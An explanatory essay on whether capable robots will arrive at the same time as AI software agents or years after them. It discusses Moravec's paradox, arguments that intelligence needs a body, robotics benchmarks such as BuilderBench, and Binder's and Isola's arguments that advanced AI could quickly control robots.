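# Will Capable Robots Arrive Alongside AI Agents?

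## What software agents and robots each have to do

A software agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using a computer and its tools. It may write and run programs, search the web, fill in forms or edit documents. A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them through motors. Physical work requires two broad abilities, locomotion and manipulation. Locomotion means moving the robot's own body on legs or wheels without falling or colliding. Manipulation means handling objects with a gripper or hand, such as by grasping, moving or fitting them. Many newer robots use neural networks closely related to those in software agents, and researchers disagree about whether progress in agents will soon bring progress in robots.

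In autumn 2026, AI agents could do a good deal of skilled computer work, though unevenly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Without human help, the company's agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (the running of finished models). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models averaged 65% in October on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Robots were further behind and still failed at most household tasks, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey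 from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

### Three claims and three dates

People discussing robots and general intelligence often confuse three claims. The embodiment claim is that a machine needs a body before it can be generally intelligent. The "together" claim is that capable robots will arrive at about the same time as capable agents. The "later" claim is that robots will follow agents by years or decades.

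The embodiment claim concerns what is possible, while the other two are forecasts, so evidence for one may have no bearing on another. An agent that mastered every kind of intellectual work without a body would refute the embodiment claim but neither forecast. A robot that could tidy any home next year would support the "together" claim but would not show whether agents had needed bodies. However, anyone who believes that general intelligence requires a body and that good robots are decades away must also believe that general intelligence is decades away. The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early form of the "later" claim in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), arguing that computers might soon automate most information work while people still did construction, repair, cleaning and transport.

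A robot skill can "arrive" in at least three senses: when someone first demonstrates it, when it works reliably for a customer, and when large numbers of robots use it. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose former company has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, predicts separate dates for such stages. For a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, his *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* lists a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. He now doubts even the product dates, since no laboratory has shown the skill. He writes that the "homes" in promotional films are movie sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody in them.

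Self-driving cars show how long a technology can take to get from early demonstrations to deployment. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich, his first ride in one of Google's cars in 2012, and another ride in San Francisco in 2026, by which time the operator Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in the city. The first ride came 25 years after the talk, and 14 years later the fleet was still tiny compared with the number of ordinary cars. This is only one case, and perhaps an unusually slow one, because a car at speed can kill people and so has to meet a higher safety standard than a machine that carries plates.

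*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of robot abilities for Epoch AI, uses a finer scale with five levels: early research, two laboratory stages, pilot deployment and production deployment. Two jobs that look much the same to a casual viewer can fall at different levels. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated package sorting by a humanoid from the company Figure as "validated in lab", based on an hour-long uncut demonstration. They rated the picking of varied warehouse goods as in production, citing Amazon's Vulcan arm, which works in a zone without people.

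For software, the demonstration and deployment dates are usually closer together, because a second copy of a program costs almost nothing. Brooks agrees but adds that software also typically takes 20 years or more to spread. A fair comparison therefore uses the same milestone for both technologies. Many casual claims that robots are lagging or catching up instead compare the deployment date of one with the demonstration date of the other.

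### Clearing a table

A family might ask a robot to clear the table after dinner and a software agent to tidy a shared folder by filing the receipts and deleting the duplicates. Both jobs involve looking, deciding, acting and correcting mistakes.

A software agent reads file names and contents as exact symbols, and gets the same symbols if it reads them again. A robot's software has to work out from camera images which patch of colour is a plate, how far away it is, and whether the glass behind the jug is full. Pretraining on text and pictures helps a great deal with this. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges explains that such models start a new task already understanding what a teapot is and that someone might want to fill it. An object's condition can be harder to recognise than its identity. Rivière and Denain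 list dried rather than fresh food residue, and a nearly full rather than nearly empty dishwasher, among the variations that robots have yet to master.

The two jobs are most alike in planning. A language model can easily write out the steps for clearing a table, such as removing the glasses first and scraping the plates before stacking them. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that chatbot technology now lets robots plan and perform multistep tasks such as emptying a dishwasher, "in demos, at least". However, a software agent can test its plan on a copy of the folder it is working on, then discard the copy. A robot's plan has to account for how far its arm can reach and what its elbow may knock over, and it goes out of date when a guest moves a glass.

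A robot then has to turn its plan into motion. Its degrees of freedom are the independent ways in which it can move, roughly one for each joint. Putting a gripper at any position and angle takes six, three for position and three for orientation. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested language models on an arm with seven degrees of freedom, a four-legged robot with 12 and a humanoid with 29. Each degree of freedom has to be controlled from moment to moment, and they affect one another. For example, when a humanoid lifts a stack of plates, its balance shifts.

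The control interface is the level at which a model commands a robot. At the lowest level in Berman and colleagues' tests, the model set the torque (turning force) of each motor. At the highest, it gave an instruction such as "walk forward" and a pretrained policy worked out the joint movements. A policy is a learned function that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. In between, the model could write a controller program or train its own policy through reinforcement learning, which is scored trial and error. "An AI controlled a robot" may describe any of these, and the choice of interface strongly affected how well the models did. A software agent nearly always works at a high level. For example, it can delete a file with a stable, documented command and doesn't have to control the disk itself.

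Latency is the delay between sensing something and acting on it. According to Berman and colleagues, direct real-time control of a legged robot takes roughly 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Language models answering without extended reasoning managed 0.2 to 0.4 a second, or one every two and a half to five seconds. The researchers paused the simulator while each model computed its answer, but a real robot that has begun to fall can't be paused. A fixed arm can tolerate much more delay, since both it and the plate can hold still. Delay hardly matters for the folder task. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 72.6% on a test of computer use while taking roughly 40 minutes a task.

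A robot's latency is a separate problem from its working speed. Rivière and Denain found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but did not consider this the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day or clear the table while the family is asleep. A robot that works slowly still needs to react within a fraction of a second when a glass starts to tip.

A robot has to manage contact, which has no real counterpart in the folder, where a click either registers or does not. When the robot's fingers close on a plate, they hide its rim from the camera, and the hold then depends on force and slip. The robot can drop the plate by gripping too lightly or snap the stem of a wine glass by gripping too hard. In Columbia Engineering's example of putting a coin in a slot, the hand has to hold the coin, feel for the slot, avoid its edges and slide the coin in. People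 do this largely by touch, but the designer interviewed by Scientific American says touch sensors are far behind cameras, more expensive and more delicate.

A robot handling a whole table of dishes will make mistakes. Berman and colleagues divide a single pick-and-place into five stages: identifying the object, moving the arm, aligning the gripper, grasping, and then carrying and placing. They note that an error at any stage can ruin the attempt, although the robot can usually correct it. Suppose each stage succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others. The robot would then handle one dish successfully about 95% of the time, but ten in a row only about 61% of the time. If it could notice and repair nine errors in ten, its chance of handling all ten successfully would rise to about 95%.

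Software agents can recover from most mistakes easily. An agent can back up a folder, check its work, and restore the folder to try again, or it can make several attempts in parallel and keep the best. Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, are harder to undo, but a careful user can require approval for those few. By contrast, almost every action a robot takes in the dining room has a permanent effect. A dropped glass stays broken, and the robot then has to deal with wet shards that its training data may never have contained.

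When a robot fails, a person often has to fix the problem. Amazon's Vulcan requests human help with items it cannot handle. Other robots depend on teleoperation, in which a person controls them remotely to do the work or to record training data. Brooks says that food-delivery robots always have a remote operator who can take over when something goes wrong. A video of a robot clearing a table is therefore weak evidence of autonomy unless the viewer knows that nobody was controlling it.

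### Moravec's paradox

The contrast between the folder and the table is old. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and mobility. This became known as Moravec's paradox. It grew out of experience that Moravec (1991) describes in *The Universal Robot*. In the early 1970s, laboratories attached cameras and arms to their computers. Programs that reasoned did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely.

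Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has shaped large parts of the brain for both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. They overestimate how hard chess is compared with walking because everybody can walk but few play chess well.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thinks the age of a skill is too crude a guide to how hard it is to automate. Basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil argues that a skill should be hard to automate if it is old and doing it better also gave a large advantage in survival and reproduction. The genome holds about 400 megabytes, while the brain's connections hold something like 100 terabytes, so evolution can't have stored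 the skill itself in the genome. It must instead have shaped the brain's design and way of learning so that people learn movement from much less data than machines need. Erdil concluded that software engineering and the abstract parts of research would be automated before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons, and that order has held in the two years since.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has ever tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, but researchers find these uninteresting and leave them out. The remaining tasks will then show an inverse relationship between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines, even if none exists across all tasks. Narayanan's best counterexample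 is object recognition, which people cited as an instance of the paradox until deep learning transformed it around 2012. The main ideas behind that breakthrough already existed when Moravec's book came out. Money may also account for part of the gap. *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*, a 2023 article, attributes the lag of robotics partly to its smaller resources.

The paradox also does a poor job of explaining which physical tasks are hard for robots. Gordon (2025) reports in *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* that robots which can dance and kickbox still struggle with simple human movements. Backflips and stair climbing both rely on balance mechanisms that evolved long ago, so evolutionary age does not explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that a robot can practice the same backflip many times on a flat floor, whereas staircases vary. Rivière and Denain found a similar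 split between navigation, which companies already sell, and manipulation, most of which remains in the laboratory.

The paradox gives some reason to expect agents before robots, and a reason not to treat success at mathematics as evidence of skill with plates. It does not show how long the gap will last, and Moravec never thought it permanent. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary computing power in the 2020s. The 1991 timetable predicted general-purpose robots that could handle most objects between 2000 and 2010, and machines able to replace people in every essential task after 2050. The date for handling most objects passed 16 years ago.

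## The view that intelligence needs a body

Moravec used the long evolution of seeing and moving to explain why those skills are hard to automate. Rodney Brooks drew a stronger conclusion from the same history in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). He argued that researchers should first build machines that cope with the physical world, and that reasoning would then be fairly simple to add.

At the time, most AI programs worked on symbols that stood for objects and the relations between them. In one classic puzzle, a monkey has to move a box to reach some bananas, and the program receives facts about boxes, bananas and what is above what. Brooks objected that no single description of a scene suits every purpose. A program that has to decide whether the bananas are rotten, for example, needs different facts. Brooks argued in "Intelligence without Representation" (1991) that picking out the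 relevant facts is the hard part of the problem, and that the programmers had done it themselves.

Brooks instead proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, that an intelligent system must base its internal representations on the physical world, through sensors and motors. Typed input and output would not be enough. A robot built this way hardly needs an internal description of its surroundings, because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and complete, so the robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough.

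One of Brooks's robots, Herbert, wandered around offices collecting empty soda cans. The parts of its program didn't send each other messages. A laser-based detector found a can and lined the robot up with it. The arm's program detected only that the wheels had stopped, which triggered the arm to start reaching. When something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, the hand closed. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and the robot would take it as if it had found the can itself.

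The robot Herbert could deal with many different cluttered desks, but this did not show that extending the same approach would lead to reasoning. Brooks admitted that this was a hope and called the hypothesis empirical. His main reason for the hope was that symbols appeared so late in the history of life. He dated the first vertebrates to about 550 million years ago and writing to less than 5,000 years ago.

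The same dates could mean that progress sped up because symbols are powerful, in which case researchers should start with symbols. Brooks replied that mobile robots built on symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones. That was a fair reply in 1990, but it applied only to robots. The dates also show only one order in which intelligence can develop. A language model starts with a huge store of text written by people with bodies, which evolution did not have.

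### The symbol grounding problem

Brooks's objection to symbols was mostly practical, but the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised one about meaning in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). A program follows rules to manipulate symbols by their shape, and people interpret the results. Harnad asked how the symbols could mean anything to the program itself. He compared its position to that of someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more words, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to.

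In Harnad's solution, a set of basic words gets its meaning from the senses. The system keeps copies of what its sensors pick up, which let it judge how alike two things are. It then learns from many examples which features distinguish horses from everything else, and attaches the name "horse" to them. Once it has learned "stripes" in the same way, it can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" alone, and could recognise a zebra the first time it saw one. Harnad thought a neural network might be able to do the learning.

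This solution doesn't require a body. Only the basic words need to be tied to sensory experience, and a camera fixed to a wall could supply the sight of horses and stripes.

Researchers disagree about how far the problem applies to language models. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad aimed it only at symbolic AI, older programs that follow explicit rules. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) suggests that a symbol's meaning may rest on other symbols. By contrast, *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) treats text as having the same problem as other symbols, because many words get their meaning from our experience of the world.

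### Turing's two routes

Forty years before Brooks and Harnad, Alan Turing described two approaches to machine intelligence in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). He wrote that many people thought it best to begin with a very abstract activity such as chess. Alternatively, researchers could give a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English as they would a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing did not know which was right and thought people should try both.

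Turing did not think a machine would need a whole body, even if it were taught like a child. Without legs it could not fill the coal scuttle, but teachers could still educate it as long as they and the machine could communicate with each other. He gave the example of Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American author. This example is weaker than it looks because Keller had touch, taste, smell and the bodily senses, and was not deaf and blind from birth, as the philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024).

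Turing had been more favourable to bodies in "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 paper that remained unpublished until 1970. According to Brooks, in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, Turing proposed replacing a person part by part with cameras, microphones, wheels and so on, controlled remotely by a very large computer. Turing called this probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but dismissed it as too slow and impractical. He preferred to find out what a brain more or less without a body could do, and suggested five fields for it: games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. The embodied route may have been surer, but programs without bodies are now strong in all five fields, so it was not the only one.

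### Is thought partly made of bodily activity?

The claim that intelligence needs a body has at least three versions. In the first, thought partly consists of bodily activity, so nothing without a body could think. In the second, thought needs no body, but a thinker can learn concepts only through one. In the third, physical experience is useful training, but a machine might find a substitute for it.

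Chalmers argues that thinking does not require ever having had the capacity to sense. He extends this to the view that thinking requires a body, since he counts awareness of one's own body as a sense and says that the same arguments apply to movement. He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that has never had any senses or even mental images. It might judge that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Nothing in this description seems contradictory, and Chalmers holds that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless there is a particular reason to think otherwise.

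One such reason would be that all thinking partly consists of bodily processes. Chalmers replies that recent work in psychology makes it much more plausible that only some thinking does. Imagining a dance step may well draw on the ability to move, but there is little sign that adding two and two does. Even a finding about all human thought would not settle the matter for machines, because they might think differently.

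Chalmers calls this a brisk overview and not a decisive argument. Its weak point is the step from what is conceivable to what is possible. People could once conceive of water that was not H₂O, and thinking might likewise turn out to have a hidden nature that involves the body. Chalmers replies that a machine meeting every ordinary requirement for thinking would still be on a par with human thinkers, whatever we called its activity. That is surely enough for forecasting, since a software agent could take an accountant's job whether or not it "really" thinks.

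For the same reason, the record of software agents cannot strictly refute this version, since its defenders can reply that the agents don't think, but it does refute the prediction that machines without bodies won't be able to do skilled intellectual work. Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) tests whether models can build web applications from scratch. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 83.52%, taking about 41 minutes a test. Agents' performance is still uneven, as OpenAI's and Epoch's results show.

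### Can a machine learn concepts without a body?

The version about learning is easier to test. Language models trained only on text can discuss horses, translate sentences about them and explain how a zebra differs from one. If Harnad's dictionary were a good model of that training, they should never have learned to use words sensibly. They probably learned because a large collection of text contains far more than a dictionary does. It records how people used each word in many situations, and so preserves much of the structure of the world they were describing.

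Chalmers cites experiments by the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and colleagues that support this explanation. They found that models trained on text about colours arrange the colours internally in nearly the same pattern as models that also process images. The result for spatial directions was similar.

A defender of Harnad could reply that the text-trained model still doesn't know what red looks like, and Chalmers partly agrees. He holds that a thinker with only language would have an incomplete grasp of "red", "loud" and "painful", and of bodily actions such as walking and dancing, and would not fully understand how to ride a bicycle. Such a thinker could still think about Barack Obama or water, because its words trace back through other speakers to the man and the substance.

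Therefore, not all concepts require a body, though those tied to sensation and movement may. Few of these matter much to an agent that builds web applications, but a robot may need several.

Machines might not have been able to learn all this in a world without bodies. Their text came from people who could see, walk and pick things up, which Chalmers describes as an indirect sort of sensory grounding. Many current models also learn from photographs. A machine that started without human records might need a body, or at least senses, to learn the same concepts. But any machine built today can use those records, so it can draw on people's physical experience.

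### LeCun and Li on the physical world

Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, two of the best-known critics of language models, now argue mainly about training and design, and less about bodies. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, once put more weight on the body. In a 2022 essay that Chalmers quotes, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that language models have "no stable body or abiding world to be sentient of", so their common sense is only "skin deep".

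LeCun's current argument is about prediction. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that a system unable to predict the consequences of its actions has "a very bad way to produce an action", and perhaps a dangerous one. He left Meta to co-found AI Labs, known as AMI Labs, which builds world models, systems that learn how their surroundings change and what their own actions would do. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* describes the aim as understanding the physical world the way a child or an animal does. In *AI for the Real World*, LeCun tells Gamble that real reasoning is a kind of internal simulation. The system tries out possible actions in its model and plans from the top down, much as someone planning a trip to Paris settles the main stages without thinking about individual muscles.

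WIRED's *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI* quotes LeCun as calling the idea that language models can be extended to human-level intelligence "complete nonsense". French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports him saying that language models are "completely useless, essentially" for "real signals" such as video or industrial sensor data.

Some of LeCun's argument is overstated. He told Gamble that language models cannot really search for an answer and just produce a token, a small piece of text. That is hard to reconcile with agents that write a program, run it, read the error message and try something else. He also defines intelligence as the ability "to solve new problems you've not been trained to solve", and models that prove new theorems have at least some of that ability. The lack of domestic robots, which he also mentions, is better evidence for his view. But a world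 model could learn a great deal from video, so the machine might need recordings of the physical world rather than a body.

Li, a Stanford computer scientist and co-founder of World Labs, emphasises space. In *From Words to Worlds*, she calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark". In a passage quoted in the University of Virginia's *Spatial Intelligence*, she writes that leading models which handle images as well as text "rarely perform better than chance" at estimating distance, orientation and size. They also could not navigate mazes or predict basic physics. The essay dates from late 2025, so newer models may no longer fail in all these ways.

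"You can't put out a fire with language alone," Li says in TMTPost's *Fei-Fei Li Lays Out Vision for Spatial Intelligence and Hybrid World Models*. She is right, although language can help, as when a dispatcher sends firefighters by telephone. Li thinks robots will need to keep learning as they work, but much of their training could take place in simulation. Li, Li and Casado (2026) discuss this possibility in *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics*, after World Labs bought SceniX, a company working on simulation for robots.

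If sensory training improved models' general reasoning, it should raise their scores on written tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 came in a text-only version and a version that could also process images. Chalmers notes that the two typically did about equally well on standardised tests such as law exams. GPT-4 is an old model, and looking at pictures is very different from handling objects. Still, the comparison gives no sign that vision greatly improves general reasoning.

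### Learning by interaction

Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach (2026), a group based at Princeton, think current models need to learn by experiment. In *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, they note that today's models learn mainly from material people have produced, which works well where people are already experts. To find out something nobody knows, an agent has to try things, see what happens and revise its guesses. They argue that the range of possible skills and discoveries is too vast for any system to memorise in advance.

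*BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) tests this with toy blocks. A simulated robot arm with a two-fingered gripper has to build 51 different structures. The agent reads the position of every block as text and can use ready-made commands, such as picking up a block and placing it at given coordinates, so it seldom has to deal with the details of movement. The researchers tested agents based on GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. In one set-up, the agent had three attempts at each structure and kept notes on what had gone wrong.

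With these notes, the agents solved on average over 90% of the easy tasks, most of which only require picking up blocks and placing them in order. The best agent, based on Gemini 3 Flash, solved two of the 27 hard tasks, and the others solved none.

One of the hard structures is a T made of three cubes, each 4 cm wide, with one at the bottom and two side by side on top. If the cubes all face the same way, the centre of each upper cube lies exactly above an edge of the lower one, 2 cm from its middle, so the slightest nudge tips it off. Turning the lower cube by 45 degrees solves this, because its corners then reach half a diagonal from the middle, or 2√2 ≈ 2.8 cm, and support both upper cubes under their centres. The agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 kept trying the unstable arrangement. In its notes, it mentioned "angling" as a possible but unlikely solution, and concluded that it could never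 place more than two of the three cubes.

Another task requires two cubes to stay in mid-air, one above the other. The robot can do this by gripping both together. Ghugare and colleagues report that the same agent guessed there was an invisible support, even though its first attempt had left the cubes on the ground. They conclude that the agents nearly always try whatever seems likely to solve the task immediately, and hardly ever make a move just to learn something.

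BuilderBench gives the Princeton argument only modest support. Ghugare and colleagues also trained seven reinforcement-learning programs from scratch, with no human data. These also failed as the structures became more complex, so interaction alone was not enough. The researchers ran each language-model test only once, gave the agents no pictures, and did not try models trained for robot control. The language models they used are also well behind those of December 2026. The researchers expect that future models might pass by memorising solutions, and say the team could then devise new tasks. Changing the tasks is reasonable, but it makes their hypothesis hard to refute. A better test would be whether an agent could build newly designed structures within a few attempts.

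Failure at BuilderBench would not show that an agent needs a body, either. The arm and blocks exist only in a simulator, and a software agent can experiment in much the same way when it changes a program to find out why it crashes. The record of software agents does not rule out that physical experience is useful training, and such experience may be indispensable for physical work. But a machine could acquire it after learning to reason, so a shortage of it could delay robots for years without delaying agents.

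## The view that capable reasoning will bring capable robots

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, expects no long wait between machines that reason and machines that handle objects. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder argues that such an AI could also do physical work through robots, for four reasons:

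1. An AI that can do every remote job already has the skills to run machinery, including real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and learning on the job.
2. Machines under remote human control have done skilled physical work for decades, so existing hardware is good enough for a competent controller.
3. Robots don't need humanlike hands, because simple grippers can do a great deal and businesses can redesign tools and workplaces around them.
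4. Machine labour will be cheap.

The fourth premise concerns cost and has no bearing on whether the AI would have the necessary skill.

Binder does not think AGI is close. Attempts to automate Binder's own job have failed, and the essay allows for AGI in 2030 or 2050. The argument is therefore about the order of events, not their dates. Ten years of agents doing most office work while robots still struggled with dishes would not disprove it, because it concerns AI that can do every remote job.

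### Does remote work require fast control?

Binder's examples of demanding remote work are mechanical engineering and animation. Both require spatial reasoning and a good sense of how objects move, but neither requires quick reactions. An engineer can spend an hour on one bracket, simulate the load and change the design. An animator can set a character's pose at a few moments, let software fill in the frames between them, and replay the result as often as needed. Much office work allows just as much delay.

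Some remote jobs need fast control, such as flying a drone or driving a vehicle over a video link. If "every remote job" includes these, the premise is true almost by definition, since operating a robot is one of the jobs. But then an AI would not qualify until it had learned to operate robots, and its progress in programming or accounting would be a poor guide to when that will happen. If the phrase excludes these jobs, an AI could qualify without having practised fast control.

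Binder mentions in another context that programming agents do not type at keyboards, which counts against the premise. A human programmer needs eyes and fingers to do the job, but an agent sends text straight to the computer, so it learns nothing about moving fingers.

The premise is more convincing for spatial reasoning. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with demonstrations of computer use that included 3D models of a house and a car's transmission. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that people then connected it to robot arms and found that it could specify the gripper's positions itself. Earlier general models had mostly passed instructions to a separate robot model. This is what we would expect if Binder's argument were right, though it is only one case and better vision might explain both abilities. Berman and colleagues already consider laboratory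 automation and light manufacturing plausible uses for a fixed arm controlled by a language model, because such an arm can tolerate delay.

An AI can partly make up for its slowness by writing a program. A small program on a drone adjusts each rotor many times a second, so the pilot doesn't have to. Similarly, a language model could write a program that reads a force sensor and stops the gripper as soon as it touches a glass. *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr et al., 2026) found that coding agents with no robot training wrote programs that responded to sensor readings in about half of their attempts at simulated tasks. Agents are very good at programming, and that skill carries over here.

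Such a program can only deal with situations that the agent foresaw. *RobotWorld* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulations that paused while the agents thought. It found that they could write sophisticated control programs but still lost hold of objects, corrected errors too late or mistook unfinished tasks for finished ones. An agent that has mastered office work would probably have the planning skills and spatial judgement to direct a robot, but it might lack the fine control needed to use them.

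A better version of Binder's argument relies on learning. Much of robotics engineering is remote work, so an AI that could do every remote job could write simulators, train policies and find out why they failed. It could start without any skill at handling objects. Binder seems to have had something like this in mind in an earlier post, *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, which calls robots' lack of dexterity "straightforwardly solvable" given advanced AI.

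That may well be right, but it doesn't show how long the solution would take. An AI might write the code for a new grasp in a minute, but a real arm that takes ten seconds per attempt would need almost three hours to try it 1,000 times. Using more arms would shorten the wait but cost more. An accurate simulator could avoid most of the wait, but somebody would have to check it against real objects.

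### What teleoperation proves

Binder's evidence that hardware is good enough comes from teleoperation. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have also used remotely controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than any human arm for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program each motion in advance at great expense.

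The inference is sound within limits. Suppose a person can fit a valve by operating a robot remotely, seeing only through its cameras. The robot's motors, gripper and cameras must then be good enough for that job. If the same robot can't fit the valve by itself, the fault must lie in its software.

However, the operator has been handling objects since infancy. A person can tell from a slight tilt that the valve is slipping, and can use sight to make up for much of the gripper's missing sense of touch. Teleoperation shows that the hardware is good enough for a controller with human skill. The premise about remote jobs was meant to establish that an AI would have that skill, so evidence from teleoperation can't make up for a weakness in that premise. A less skilled AI might need better hardware than a person does, such as fingertips with a sense of touch. Eventually an AI might manage with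 worse hardware, since it could watch several cameras at once and would never get tired.

Binder's cases are also unusual. Binder concedes that remote control was worthwhile only when nobody could be there in person. Inside a reactor, a slow and expensive machine may be the only way to get the work done, so the customer accepts one that a restaurant would reject. Surgical robots are a better example of fine work, but they use instruments made for surgery, and staff beside the table prepare the patient and change the instruments.

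Teleoperation may have stayed in these niches simply because it saves no labour. A restaurant with a remote-controlled robot would have to pay for both the robot and its operator, instead of just a waiter. Binder argues that AI would remove the operator's wage and so make general-purpose machines worth building.

This is a good reply, but operators can live where wages are low, as many call-centre workers do. If robots now on sale could do most manual work under human control, companies should be able to make money by hiring operators abroad, at least for jobs where the delay of a long-distance connection is acceptable. Researchers could test Binder's claim before AGI arrives by tracking whether that business grows or, more directly, by giving skilled operators a broad sample of household and factory jobs and recording how many they finish and how long they take.

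### Simple grippers and redesigned workplaces

Binder calls the human hand remarkable but thinks that most work can be done without it, citing the split-hook prosthesis that amputees use to farm and weld. The hook has two rigid fingers, operated by a cable, and no sense of touch. But the wearer guides it with a human brain and shoulder, and often steadies the work with a second hand. This evidence has the same weakness as the evidence from teleoperation, because it shows how much a skilled user can do with a crude tool.

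The case for redesign is stronger. Binder argues that production demands dexterity today because people designed each process around workers with hands. A robot does not have to pick up a drill and squeeze the trigger if the drill is mounted on its arm.

This works best in factories and warehouses, where one owner controls the layout, the tools and often the product, and where the same job comes up thousands of times. Manufacturers have redesigned work around industrial arms for decades, but they have tended to use people for jobs that vary too much to justify the cost of programming an arm. An AI that worked out the motions itself would remove much of that cost, so it is reasonable to expect robots to take over many of these jobs.

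It is much harder to redesign an old house around a robot plumber, or a family dinner around a robot that clears the table. The premise is therefore a reason to expect capable robots in industry well before they appear in homes. That is enough for Binder, who forecasts industrial output and considers it irrelevant whether AI can replace babysitters. Binder imagines a workforce made up mainly of factory arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on mobile bases. But someone who accepts the whole argument could still expect household robots to arrive much later than agents.

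### Robots as tools for a model in the cloud

Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, is concerned more with how fast a skill could spread among robots than with how skilled they will become. In *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026), he notes that language models already use calculators, search engines and computers as tools. He expects them to use robots in the same way, with Claude, for instance, as "the puppeteer of a robot body". The robot sends its camera images and other sensor readings over the internet to a model in a data centre. The model chooses the next movement and sends back a command, which the robot carries out before sending new readings.

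Programmers can already connect an AI agent to a robot with very little code. With the robot library from Strands Agents, a programmer adds a robot to an agent's list of tools and types "pick up the red cube". The same code runs a simulated arm or a real one. In a conference talk covered by AI Engineer (2026), a presenter said the library supports more than 40 robots.

Isola writes that most robot intelligence today runs on the robot itself, in a model customised for that type of machine. Each improvement therefore has to be engineered separately for each type. If there were 40 types of robot and three much better models came out in a year, fitting every model to every type would take 120 projects. With a model in the cloud, engineers would connect each type once, and every later improvement would reach all 40 at the same time, without new processors, sensors or motors. The data centres that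 serve language models already exist, whereas Isola describes the technology for robots' own "brains" as immature, with researchers betting on several different approaches.

Huxiu's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports such an upgrade. Jim Fan, a robotics director at Nvidia, said his team switched its system to GPT-6 Astra the day the model was released, and that the system's scores on all the team's benchmarks rose to about 99% overnight. Scores this high may mean the tests were too easy. Chu and colleagues also reached 99.0% on one benchmark, but only 28.1% on unfamiliar kitchen tasks with several steps.

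The saving also depends on whether one model can control many different robots, and there is some evidence that it can. *RACAS* (2026) describes a single system that controlled three very different robots without training. In *Alignment Drives Reuse* (2026), skills that GPT-6 Astra had learned on four robots worked 74.0% of the time on new robots, compared with 88.5% on the original four.

Isola concedes that robots under a language model's control are "still far less performant than dedicated solutions". Language models would change how many robots gain some ability, and this could shorten the usual long gap between a first demonstration and widespread use. Isola predicted that people would test many language models on robots this year, and they already have. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test on a simulated humanoid, which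 followed an October test on real robot arms.

Isola also concedes two practical limits. Commands arrive slowly, because the model's reasoning takes time and the internet adds delay. This kind of control may also be less reliable than established robot systems, which matters most where a mistake could hurt someone. Isola suspects that engineers will overcome both limits, but gives no date.

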